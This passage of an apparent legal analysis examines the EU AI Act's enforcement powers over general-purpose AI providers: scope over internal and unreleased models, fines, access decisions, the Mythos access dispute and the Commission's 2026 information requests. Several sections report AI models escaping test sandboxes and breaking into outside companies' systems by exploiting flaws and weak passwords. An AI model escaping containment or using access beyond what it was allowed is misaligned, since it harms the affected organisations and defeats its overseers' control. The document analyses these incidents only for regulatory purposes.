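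The weakness of this argument is that it relies on a recital. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), the Court of Justice held that a law's preamble is not binding and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Recital 97 also contains the exception for purely internal processes and the statement that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could say that the Commission was using the preamble to extend Article 2. The Commission would reply that it was only interpreting "placing on the market", and EU courts do use recitals to interpret ambiguous terms. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

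The argument also applies only to systems for use in the Union. If a company lets its engineers in Paris use an internal agent, the model may be covered, but the company has a strong case that it is not if only staff in San Francisco can use the agent. An American company could therefore keep an internal model outside the Act fairly easily by denying its European staff access. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers when the output of their AI systems is used in the Union, which Pistillo thinks could include research results sent to colleagues there. But that provision applies to systems, and the AI Office's powers under Articles 91 and 92 concern models.

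A company that used an internal model to automate its AI research could also claim the exemption for scientific research and development in Article 2(6). The claim would be weak if the company also used the model for legal work or intended to sell it, since research would not be the model's sole purpose.

### Unreleased successors and models from before August 2025

Whether the Act covers an unreleased successor depends partly on whether it counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of data. PPC Land reports that the guidelines treat any later development of the model by the provider as part of the same lifecycle.

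The table applies this to a company that carried out one large pre-training run in early 2025 (run A) and another in 2026 (run B).

| Version | Run | Position in autumn 2026, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, released in June 2025 | A | On the market. The provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Version 1.5, trained further and released in November 2025 | A | The same model as version 1, with the same deadline |
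| Version 1.7, available only to staff | A | A version of a model already on the market, with the same deadline |
| Version 2, available only to staff | B | A new model. Duties apply already if the company intends to release it |

This approach has an odd result, because a competitor that released a model from a new training run on the same day as version 1.5 would have had to comply at once.

The company's duties for version 2 are hard to determine because they depend on its plans. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that never releases version 2 arguably never becomes its provider. But the notification duty starts as soon as a company knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can happen long before release. That duty would make little sense if the Act didn't cover models before they reached the market. If a company claimed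 to have no plans to release a model, the Office could look for contracts with launch customers or a marketing budget. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the Office could also check the development plans in the model reports for its existing products.

Providers of models released before August 2025 have extra time to meet their obligations, but the Act does not expressly suspend the Office's powers over those models. A demand for documentation that a provider does not yet have to keep would probably fail, because the Office could not call it necessary for judging compliance. An evaluation on the risk ground does not depend on a breach of duty, so the Office could argue that it may already test a model with systemic risk released in June 2025. The provider would say that it had been promised two years to prepare.

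### Models with open weights

A developer that publishes weights where people in the EU can download them has placed the model on the market, even if it charges nothing. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, a developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to appoint an authorised representative or write the technical documentation. If that developer is based outside the EU, the AI Office may have no one in Europe to contact and few documents to request beyond the copyright policy.

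The Office's powers don't reach most people who modify a general-purpose model, because the European Commission considers them providers only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Modifiers who exceed it have to document only their changes and the new training data.

This threshold makes sense for a small business that adapts a model to answer insurance questions. It works poorly for safety, because removing safeguards can take very little compute, as Che and colleagues showed in tampering experiments. Someone who did this to an open-weight model and published the result would not become a provider under the Commission's test. The AI Office could still ask the original developer whether it had foreseen such changes, provided the original model carried systemic risk.

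### A company that leaves the EU

If a provider stops offering its model in the EU, the model has still been placed on the market there, so the Office could ask how the provider met its duties while the model was on sale. The authorised representative would still have to keep the documentation for the rest of the ten years. Chapter V normally does not apply to later models that the provider offers only outside the EU.

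Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider. It must then document training that it did not carry out and may know little about. Leaving the EU market is least effective for a developer that has published its model's weights, because copies stay on European computers.

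The Act does not give the Commission a right to have a model brought to Europe. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* reported in May 2026 that Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make Claude Mythos available to the bloc. An AFP article in The New Indian Express says that the EU had to wait months to test the model after US export control orders. The talks took place before the Commission could enforce Chapter V, so they do not show how a dispute would go now. But an EU official told AFP that the problem could recur. If an American order keeps a model off the European market, the model does not meet the market test and the Commission would again have to ask for access.

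### The models that escaped in July 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped an isolated cybersecurity test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its tests. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, explains that a setup error had given the models internet access, although their instructions described a closed simulation. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

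*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The AI Office later sent them formal requests for information. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. The legal question therefore now affects at least three of the leading developers.

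The Commission has defended its authority over such incidents in several statements to journalists. Together they amount to this argument:

1. A provider's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement.
2. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development.
3. The Commission leaves ordinary testing alone, but the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market.
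4. The Hugging Face incident had such effects, because the platform operates globally and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The statements do not entirely agree. An unnamed official told Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase", in an interview summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, told AFP that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the internal market. But if the duties start with pre-training, they apply even without a loss of control. If they depend on one, it is hard to see which duty the company was breaking before it happened.

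### When the duties begin

The lifecycle argument rests on the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. Article 2(8) is another obstacle, because it exempts testing activity "prior to" a model's release from the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never had in mind rogue agents escaping from tests.

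The exemption in Article 2(8) protects only activity before release, so the models' origins matter. If one of them came from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale, the Commission could argue that the testing involved a new version of a marketed model and that the exemption did not apply. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably respond that each version has its own release date. A company that tests a released model for new weaknesses would have little prospect of claiming the exemption.

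Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, with the aim of gathering data. Although the models attacked real companies, a break-in that nobody intended fits that definition badly, so the exception would probably not help the Commission.

### Risks from development

The Commission's strongest support is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the models' development, placing on the market or use. If the research exemption covered everything before release, "development" would refer to little more than later changes to products already on sale.

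The sceptics can answer that Article 55 applies only to providers, and that a company becomes the provider of a particular model by placing it on the market. On this view, OpenAI must consider how it developed the models it sells, but Article 55 does not apply to a model it has never sold. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models, which supports this reading.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. This suggests a compromise between the two provisions, in which the Commission could not supervise a test in progress but could examine, once the company released the model, whether it had dealt properly with the risks of developing it. A company that never released the model would not have to answer for the test under Article 55.

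Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings for December 2026 or January 2027. According to its unnamed sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, which depends on the wording of Article 55, the escape itself would not have to trigger the Act. The Commission could strengthen its case by focusing on products already on sale, for example by asking whether a company had taken loss of control seriously when it assessed a marketed model with similar abilities.

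OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to assessing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. The Commission can consider this commitment when it judges whether they have followed the Code, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a regulation. Violating the Code during exempt research would therefore not automatically breach the Act.

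### Whether an escape triggers the Act

The claim that the Act applies when an agent escapes from a test has the weakest basis in the Act's text. The Act normally applies because somebody supplies a model or system, and an escape is not supply. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent breaks out of a test. The Act's definition of "putting into service" supports his view, because it refers to supply for first use for an intended purpose.

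In *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can apply competition law to conduct outside the EU that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects within it. That case could help the Commission show that investigating a test in California is within its territorial jurisdiction, but it would still need a provision in the AI Act that covers the test.

The Commission has compared such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want authority over tests, but it is less useful as a legal argument. EU law regulates laboratories that work with genetically modified microorganisms through Directive 2009/41/EC, which is specific to contained work and requires risk assessments, containment measures and accident reports. The sceptics can point out that the AI Act has no equivalent chapter for tests.

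Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He compared the problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without its consent. Regardless of liability, a safety regulator would want to know what the company had done to prevent the model from escaping.

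The Commission has already treated the Act as covering at least some model escapes. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about models that escaped from a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That report could only have been required if the Act applied to the incident.

### The lawmakers' objection

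Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, claim that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". They were criticising the Commission for shelving separate rules on liability for harm caused by AI.

Regnier rejected the claim, telling AFP that the Commission could act against any provider that lost control of a model in a way that affected the internal market, including through cyberattacks or biological or chemical misuse. His answer does not cover a dangerous test that stays contained, so the Commission and the lawmakers may largely agree on that point.

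Benifei's view carries political weight because he helped write the Act. A court would give it much less weight, since courts interpret the text the legislature adopted, not what a negotiator says two years later. Each side also has a reason to favour its own reading. The lawmakers want new legislation, which a gap would justify, and the Commission has been telling the public that it already has everything it needs.

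### What a court would have to decide

The dispute could reach the General Court if a company challenged a binding request, an access decision or a fine. The judges would first need to establish which models were involved and whether any were versions of a product already on the EU market. If any were, the Commission could win without the court settling the scope of the research exemption.

If the model was unreleased at the time of the test, the court would have to decide whether Article 2(8) exempts the test permanently or only until the model goes on sale. The compromise that Pandit's remark suggests seems the most likely result, because it gives "development" in Article 55 a meaning and still leaves the research exemption some effect. The Office could then ask about tests of any model that the company later released in the EU, including tests in which nothing escaped.

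To reach a model that the company never released, the Commission would have to persuade the court that effects on the EU market are enough. The judges would probably refuse, because the Act contains no such trigger. They might then ask whether the company had neglected a duty attached to one of its marketed models, such as adequately securing the infrastructure that those models shared with the test.

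The date of the incidents would matter too. Chapter V already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) noted before that date. EU courts generally let authorities use new procedural powers to investigate earlier events. Authorities have less freedom to impose penalties, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence was committed, and the courts have applied the principle against retroactive penalties to competition fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

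## What the EU can do when a provider refuses

A provider that the Act clearly covers can still refuse to cooperate. For example, the Commission might order the maker of a model with systemic risk to let evaluators test a version without safety filters, and the company might decline. The Commission can then fine the company and demand that it stop supplying the model in the EU, but it cannot seize the model. If the company would rather pay the fine or leave the EU market, the evaluators will not get to test that version.

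### No right to enter or seize

Chapter V contains only duties, and the Commission's powers over model providers are in Articles 88 to 94. The coercive powers all depend on the provider to send information, open the model to evaluators or carry out measures the Commission requests. None of these articles lets officials enter an office or data centre, copy files, seal a room or take away a server.

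The European Commission's implementing regulation does not add such a right, since the provider has to grant any access the regulation covers. The Commission can "inspect" a model only by evaluating it, although the word, used in the title of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, could suggest a search of premises.

Article 75a allows inspections of a company's premises only for AI systems, but officials might come across documents about the underlying model. In *Dow Benelux* (85/87, 1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to open a new investigation after finding evidence by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Court annulled inspection decisions because the Commission had briefed its inspectors beforehand about a different suspected infringement. The Office therefore could not use a chatbot inspection as a pretext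 to search for evidence about the model. Article 75a also covers only premises in the Union, and an American developer may keep its weights and most of its engineers in the United States.

A refusal matters most for closed models, since the Office can test open-weight ones without the developer's help.

### Fines

Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

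- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The Commission can fine a provider for withholding documents or access, and it does not have to prove that the provider's model is unsafe. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

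| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For the smallest company in the table, the maximum is 15% of a year's revenue. The Act caps small companies' fines for AI systems at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. To get a lower fine, a start-up would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

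Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also describes a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no lower tier. If the fine for refusing were at most a third of the fine for a breach, a company with a serious breach to hide would do better to refuse. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a refusal as heavily as a breach.

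It is less clear whose turnover counts. Under EU competition law, turnover includes that of the whole corporate group, whereas Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover. A subsidiary that develops models but earns little could argue that its parent's revenue is irrelevant.

The Commission can enforce a fine through national courts against a company's assets in the EU. Collecting a fine from a developer without EU assets is harder, since American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' penalties. The Commission cannot fine the developer's authorised representative instead, because Article 101 applies only to providers.

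### From refusal to fine

The Commission first opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time before the deadline. Its written observations may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It can also consult the Commission's case file under conditions that protect other companies' secrets. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late.

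The implementing regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's own decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. A case about a refusal should be quicker, because the company's failure to provide access is most of the evidence. Even so, the company may have replaced the model before the Commission issues a fine.

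The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts only when the conduct ends, so a provider that keeps refusing access cannot wait for the deadline to pass. The five years restart if the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings.

If a provider sends a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission has until October 2031 to fine the provider. A related request from officials in October 2028 would extend the deadline to October 2033, and further steps could extend it to October 2036 at the latest. Any time spent in the EU courts is added to the deadline. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

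A provider can ask the EU courts to review the fine, but they can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

### The puzzle of periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment grows each day until the company complies, so it suits a dispute over withheld evidence better than a fine, which punishes a refusal after the fact. The Commission has used such payments in competition cases. In 2006 it imposed €280.5 million on Microsoft for failing to supply technical information that competitors needed, and in 2008 it added €899 million, which the General Court later reduced to €860 million.

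Article 101(1) gives the Commission power to impose only "fines". Yet its sentence on setting the amount refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the explanatory text, under which the duties should be enforceable "inter alia, by means of fines", wording that allows for other penalties but does not create them.

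The phrase is probably carried over from competition law or the Digital Services Act, which both provide for periodic payments. In *Könecke* (117/83, 1984), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A passing reference in a sentence about amounts hardly meets that standard, and an implementing regulation cannot supply a power that the Act lacks. Legislators also knew how to grant this power expressly, since the 2026 amendments allow the Commission to impose periodic payments on providers of AI systems.

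The Commission could try to get a similar effect by issuing a new access decision after each refusal and fining the company again. The company would argue that the Commission was splitting one refusal into several infringements. The Commission can avoid that argument by waiting and imposing a single larger fine, because Article 101 makes duration a factor in the amount.

### Stopping the model's sale

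According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that blocks an evaluation can prevent the Commission from requesting risk mitigation under Article 93, because that request requires an Article 92 evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The power to request compliance is of little help, because it does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission could still fine the provider for infringing Article 55 if it had other evidence. It could also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93 does not require an evaluation for this request.

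A court would want to know why withdrawing the model was necessary. The Commission's case would be strongest against a company that has not signed the Code of Practice, because such a company can hardly show that it complies by other means while refusing to explain them. Withdrawal would be harder to justify against a signatory that had sent a full model report and objected only to handing over the model's weights.

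According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. These normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

The Commission can only request that a provider withdraw a model, though it can fine a provider that ignores the request. Nothing in Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act lets officials order internet providers to block the model's API, whereas the Digital Services Act allows national authorities to ask a judge to temporarily restrict access to a service in serious cases. Companies that sell in Europe will usually obey, but a recall would do little to an open-weight model.

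#### Interim measures

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may adopt a decision ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first examination of the evidence. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

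A provider's refusal to give access could establish an infringement, but it would not show that the Commission needs to act urgently. For that, the Commission would need evidence of danger, perhaps from the provider's incident reports or another government's tests. If that evidence showed that the model could help someone attack a hospital network, the refusal would strengthen the case for acting immediately.

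A company might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, since neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions them. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could take interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The measures had to be urgent and temporary, and they had to respect the companies' essential procedural rights. The implementing regulation does not limit how long interim measures may last, so a decision without an end date would be vulnerable to challenge.

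#### Binding commitments

A dispute can also end by agreement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce a risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies settle investigations in the same way without a finding that they broke the law.

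These commitments must address a systemic risk, so a provider could not use them to settle a dispute over copyright documents. If a provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. The Commission may not be able to fine the provider for the breach alone, because Article 101 covers measures the Commission requested, and providers offer commitments themselves. Competition law, by contrast, explicitly allows fines for broken commitments, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million on that ground in 2013.

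### What the EU market is worth to a provider

A company deciding whether to refuse will compare the likely fine, the cost of complying and the revenue it would lose by leaving the EU. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it earns €5 billion a year in the EU, that equals about six weeks of EU sales. The company could afford the fine, but it would still have to give the Commission access and could be fined again. Leaving would cost it €5 billion in revenue every year. Providing access will usually be much cheaper, unless the company expects the evaluation to uncover something that would end its sales anyway.

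If the same company earns only €200 million a year in the EU, the maximum fine equals three years of its EU sales, and leaving the EU market becomes a serious option. For any company with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine exceeds a year of EU sales if the EU accounts for less than 3% of its total sales. Large fines are therefore most likely to drive out the companies that depend least on Europe. Leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier refusal, though it might make the fine harder to collect.

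A company can also keep its existing products in the EU and hold back a new one. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Holding back one model costs a company less than leaving the EU market, and Article 92 does not apply to that model unless an earlier version from the same training run is on the EU market.

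The EU has its own reason to avoid a confrontation, because European businesses that use the model would also be hurt if the provider withdrew it. Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that writing rules for a technology is different from controlling it. They cite an action plan of 7 July 2026 in which the Commission acknowledges that companies mostly develop frontier capabilities outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

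### Waiting for Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an example of a model that the EU wanted to test and another government restricted. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and considered it so good at finding software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, none of them from the EU, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). Britain's AISI tested it almost immediately. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to eight European national cybersecurity agencies and only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, which the agency had not been able to test.

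| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| Late May | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12 June | The US government restricts foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The US government exempts certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers to enforce Chapter V begin to apply |
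| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

#### What the US order barred

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

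The order required a licence for any export or transfer of the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass narrow and minor.

The order treated remote use through an API as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, calls this novel. The Commerce Department had said the opposite in three advisory opinions, and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's reading holds, even API access, the least intrusive kind the Commission could demand under Article 92, would need an American licence. European evaluators working in Anthropic's San Francisco office would need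 one too, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States.

#### How long the EU waited, and why

The EU got access about five months after the April announcement and a little over three months after Anthropic's offer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) also gives three months, but counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

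The American order explains only part of the delay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access, which the US restrictions then complicated. Even after the US eased the restrictions, foreign institutions did not know whether they would get access to the model. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* reports that one open question in June was what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return.

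The access came through negotiation. Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the Commission could enforce Chapter V, and the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with the company. ENISA, which did the testing, has no powers under Article 92. The Commission's new powers may have helped in the last five weeks of talks, but no public account mentions an access decision.

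The result was also incomplete, because ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI did not get it either. ECO quotes a British government source who told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was a sign of things to come. A voluntary arrangement had given Britain access months before the EU but did not guarantee access to the next version.

#### Whether Article 92 would have helped

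The Commission might have had a legal way to get access to Mythos 5 after 2 August. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the EU, the underlying model was on the EU market, and the Commission could have asked for the version with fewer safeguards. While the US still required a licence, an access decision would have forced Anthropic to break either EU or American law.

Article 101 does not exempt a provider whose own government forbids it to comply, but a court would probably still take the prohibition into account. In *Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20, 2021), a German telecoms company had cut off a customer that was under US sanctions, although an EU law forbade the company to comply with those sanctions. The Court of Justice required the national court to weigh the company's potential losses and its failure to apply for an exemption from the EU law. By analogy, Anthropic would be in a better position if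 it had applied for a US licence and the US government had refused. The Commission could then have restricted sales of Fable 5, but that would not have given ENISA access to Mythos any sooner.

### American objections to enforcement

The US government has opposed European enforcement against American technology companies since early 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on these companies. Later that month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, he threatened a trade investigation.

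Those disputes mostly concerned laws other than the AI Act, but in April 2025 the press reported that the US Mission to the EU had objected to the draft Code of Practice in a letter. Bloomberg expects the Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tensions, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

American pressure may affect how the Commission uses its powers. An anonymous EU official told AFP, in an article carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc may think twice before using its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. But the Commission has fined American companies billions of euros under other laws despite Washington's objections, and it sent its first AI Act requests to American developers while the dispute over digital rules continued.

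The Commission would find it harder to impose a fine or a sales ban than to send a letter. The larger the penalty, the more likely the US government is to retaliate with tariffs on European industries that have no connection to AI. Member state governments would then have reason to press the Commission to settle. It could do so by making the company's commitments binding, but only if the company offered to reduce a systemic risk.

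## How the powers have been used since August 2025

The Commission has used the mildest of its powers despite Washington's objections. By 4 December 2026 it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies and had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from tests. There is no public evidence that it had used any stronger power by then.

The Commission does not publish its letters or the replies, so this section relies on officials' speeches and interviews, a lawyer who works for providers, and journalists citing unnamed sources. These accounts sometimes conflict. The table gives the most likely order of events.

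| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First letters, on security and on copyright | The Commission confirms the letters. The exact day comes from a providers' lawyer |
| By 9 October | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents | Press reports, one of them from unnamed sources |
| 6 November | Further questions to both companies | Commissioner Virkkunen, on the record |
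| 24 November | Replies from both companies | The Commission confirms the replies. The day comes from one news site |
| December, or January 2027 | Formal proceedings against both companies planned | Unnamed sources only |

### A year without compulsion

During the first year of Chapter V, the Commission could not fine a company for not answering its questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Commissioner Virkkunen later said officials had been in very close dialogue with some developers for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies volunteered some valuable information this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, briefed the Commission on their July incidents before the enforcement powers began.

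Dialogue worked less well on copyright. Euractiv reports that many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none, and that some had ignored the Office's informal questions about copyright. Some may have had the excuse that all their models predated August 2025, but officials could not tell this from the developers' silence.

As the year ended, the Commission prepared to enforce the rules. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU had created a new team and was expanding the AI Office. The Office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with the model's provider, alongside its tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

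### The letters of August 2026

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to Monday 24 August 2026. On 26 August, Euractiv published an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the letters had gone out.

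The law-firm briefing on Mondaq dates the letters to 29 August, which must be wrong because the press had covered them three days earlier. The mistake probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about enforcement from that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes. Mätzler's date fits the other evidence, and he is well placed to know it because he works for providers.

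#### What the Office asked

One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Office asked how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the aim was to stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
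- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies watch the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions also covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Office was therefore already asking about escapes in general before it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their own models' escapes.

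The questions could show whether signatories to the Code of Practice were doing what they had described in the documents they had already sent. They may also have given the Office its first detailed look at other companies' safeguards.

The other set concerned copyright and the training summaries. Mondaq describes the recipients as companies that had not published a detailed summary and had also stayed out of informal talks. Euractiv reports that either failing was enough, so its version would also include a company that was talking to the Office but had published no summary. Euractiv's report is the better evidence because it draws on its own interview with Commissioner Virkkunen.

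#### Who received the letters

The Commission has not named the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. The spokesman told Borak that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that some were Chinese.

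The number of companies contacted is also uncertain. Euractiv and Mondaq count more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, while Borak and Boursorama apply the same figure to both subjects together. Mätzler's description may reconcile these counts. He writes that the Office wrote to providers of general-purpose models and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions. If so, the leading developers were among the 30 or so companies rather than a separate group. That would also mean all the leading developers received copyright questions, which nobody has confirmed.

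Virkkunen's statements are hard to reconcile. In August she said the request for information had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that in November she told Portuguese journalists it had gone to all the main AI companies. Perhaps the companies she left out in August were smaller ones, or the Office wrote to more companies later. Without the recipients' names, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular developer, such as Google, had to answer the security questions.

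#### The replies

Virkkunen said on 9 November that all the companies had answered the security request and that the Office was analysing the replies. Arab48 had reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. If that figure is right, at least some of the Asian companies answered. That would be useful to the Commission, which would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in Europe.

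It is unclear how informative the replies were, since a company can meet a deadline with only general statements. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, told AFP in October that the rules had already forced providers to give regulators information, but he declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express. The Commission also has not announced what it learned from the copyright replies or how many companies published a training summary after receiving a letter.

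Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine if it still does not answer. Article 91 does not require a second request, but sending one would make it harder for the company to claim that the first had looked voluntary.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

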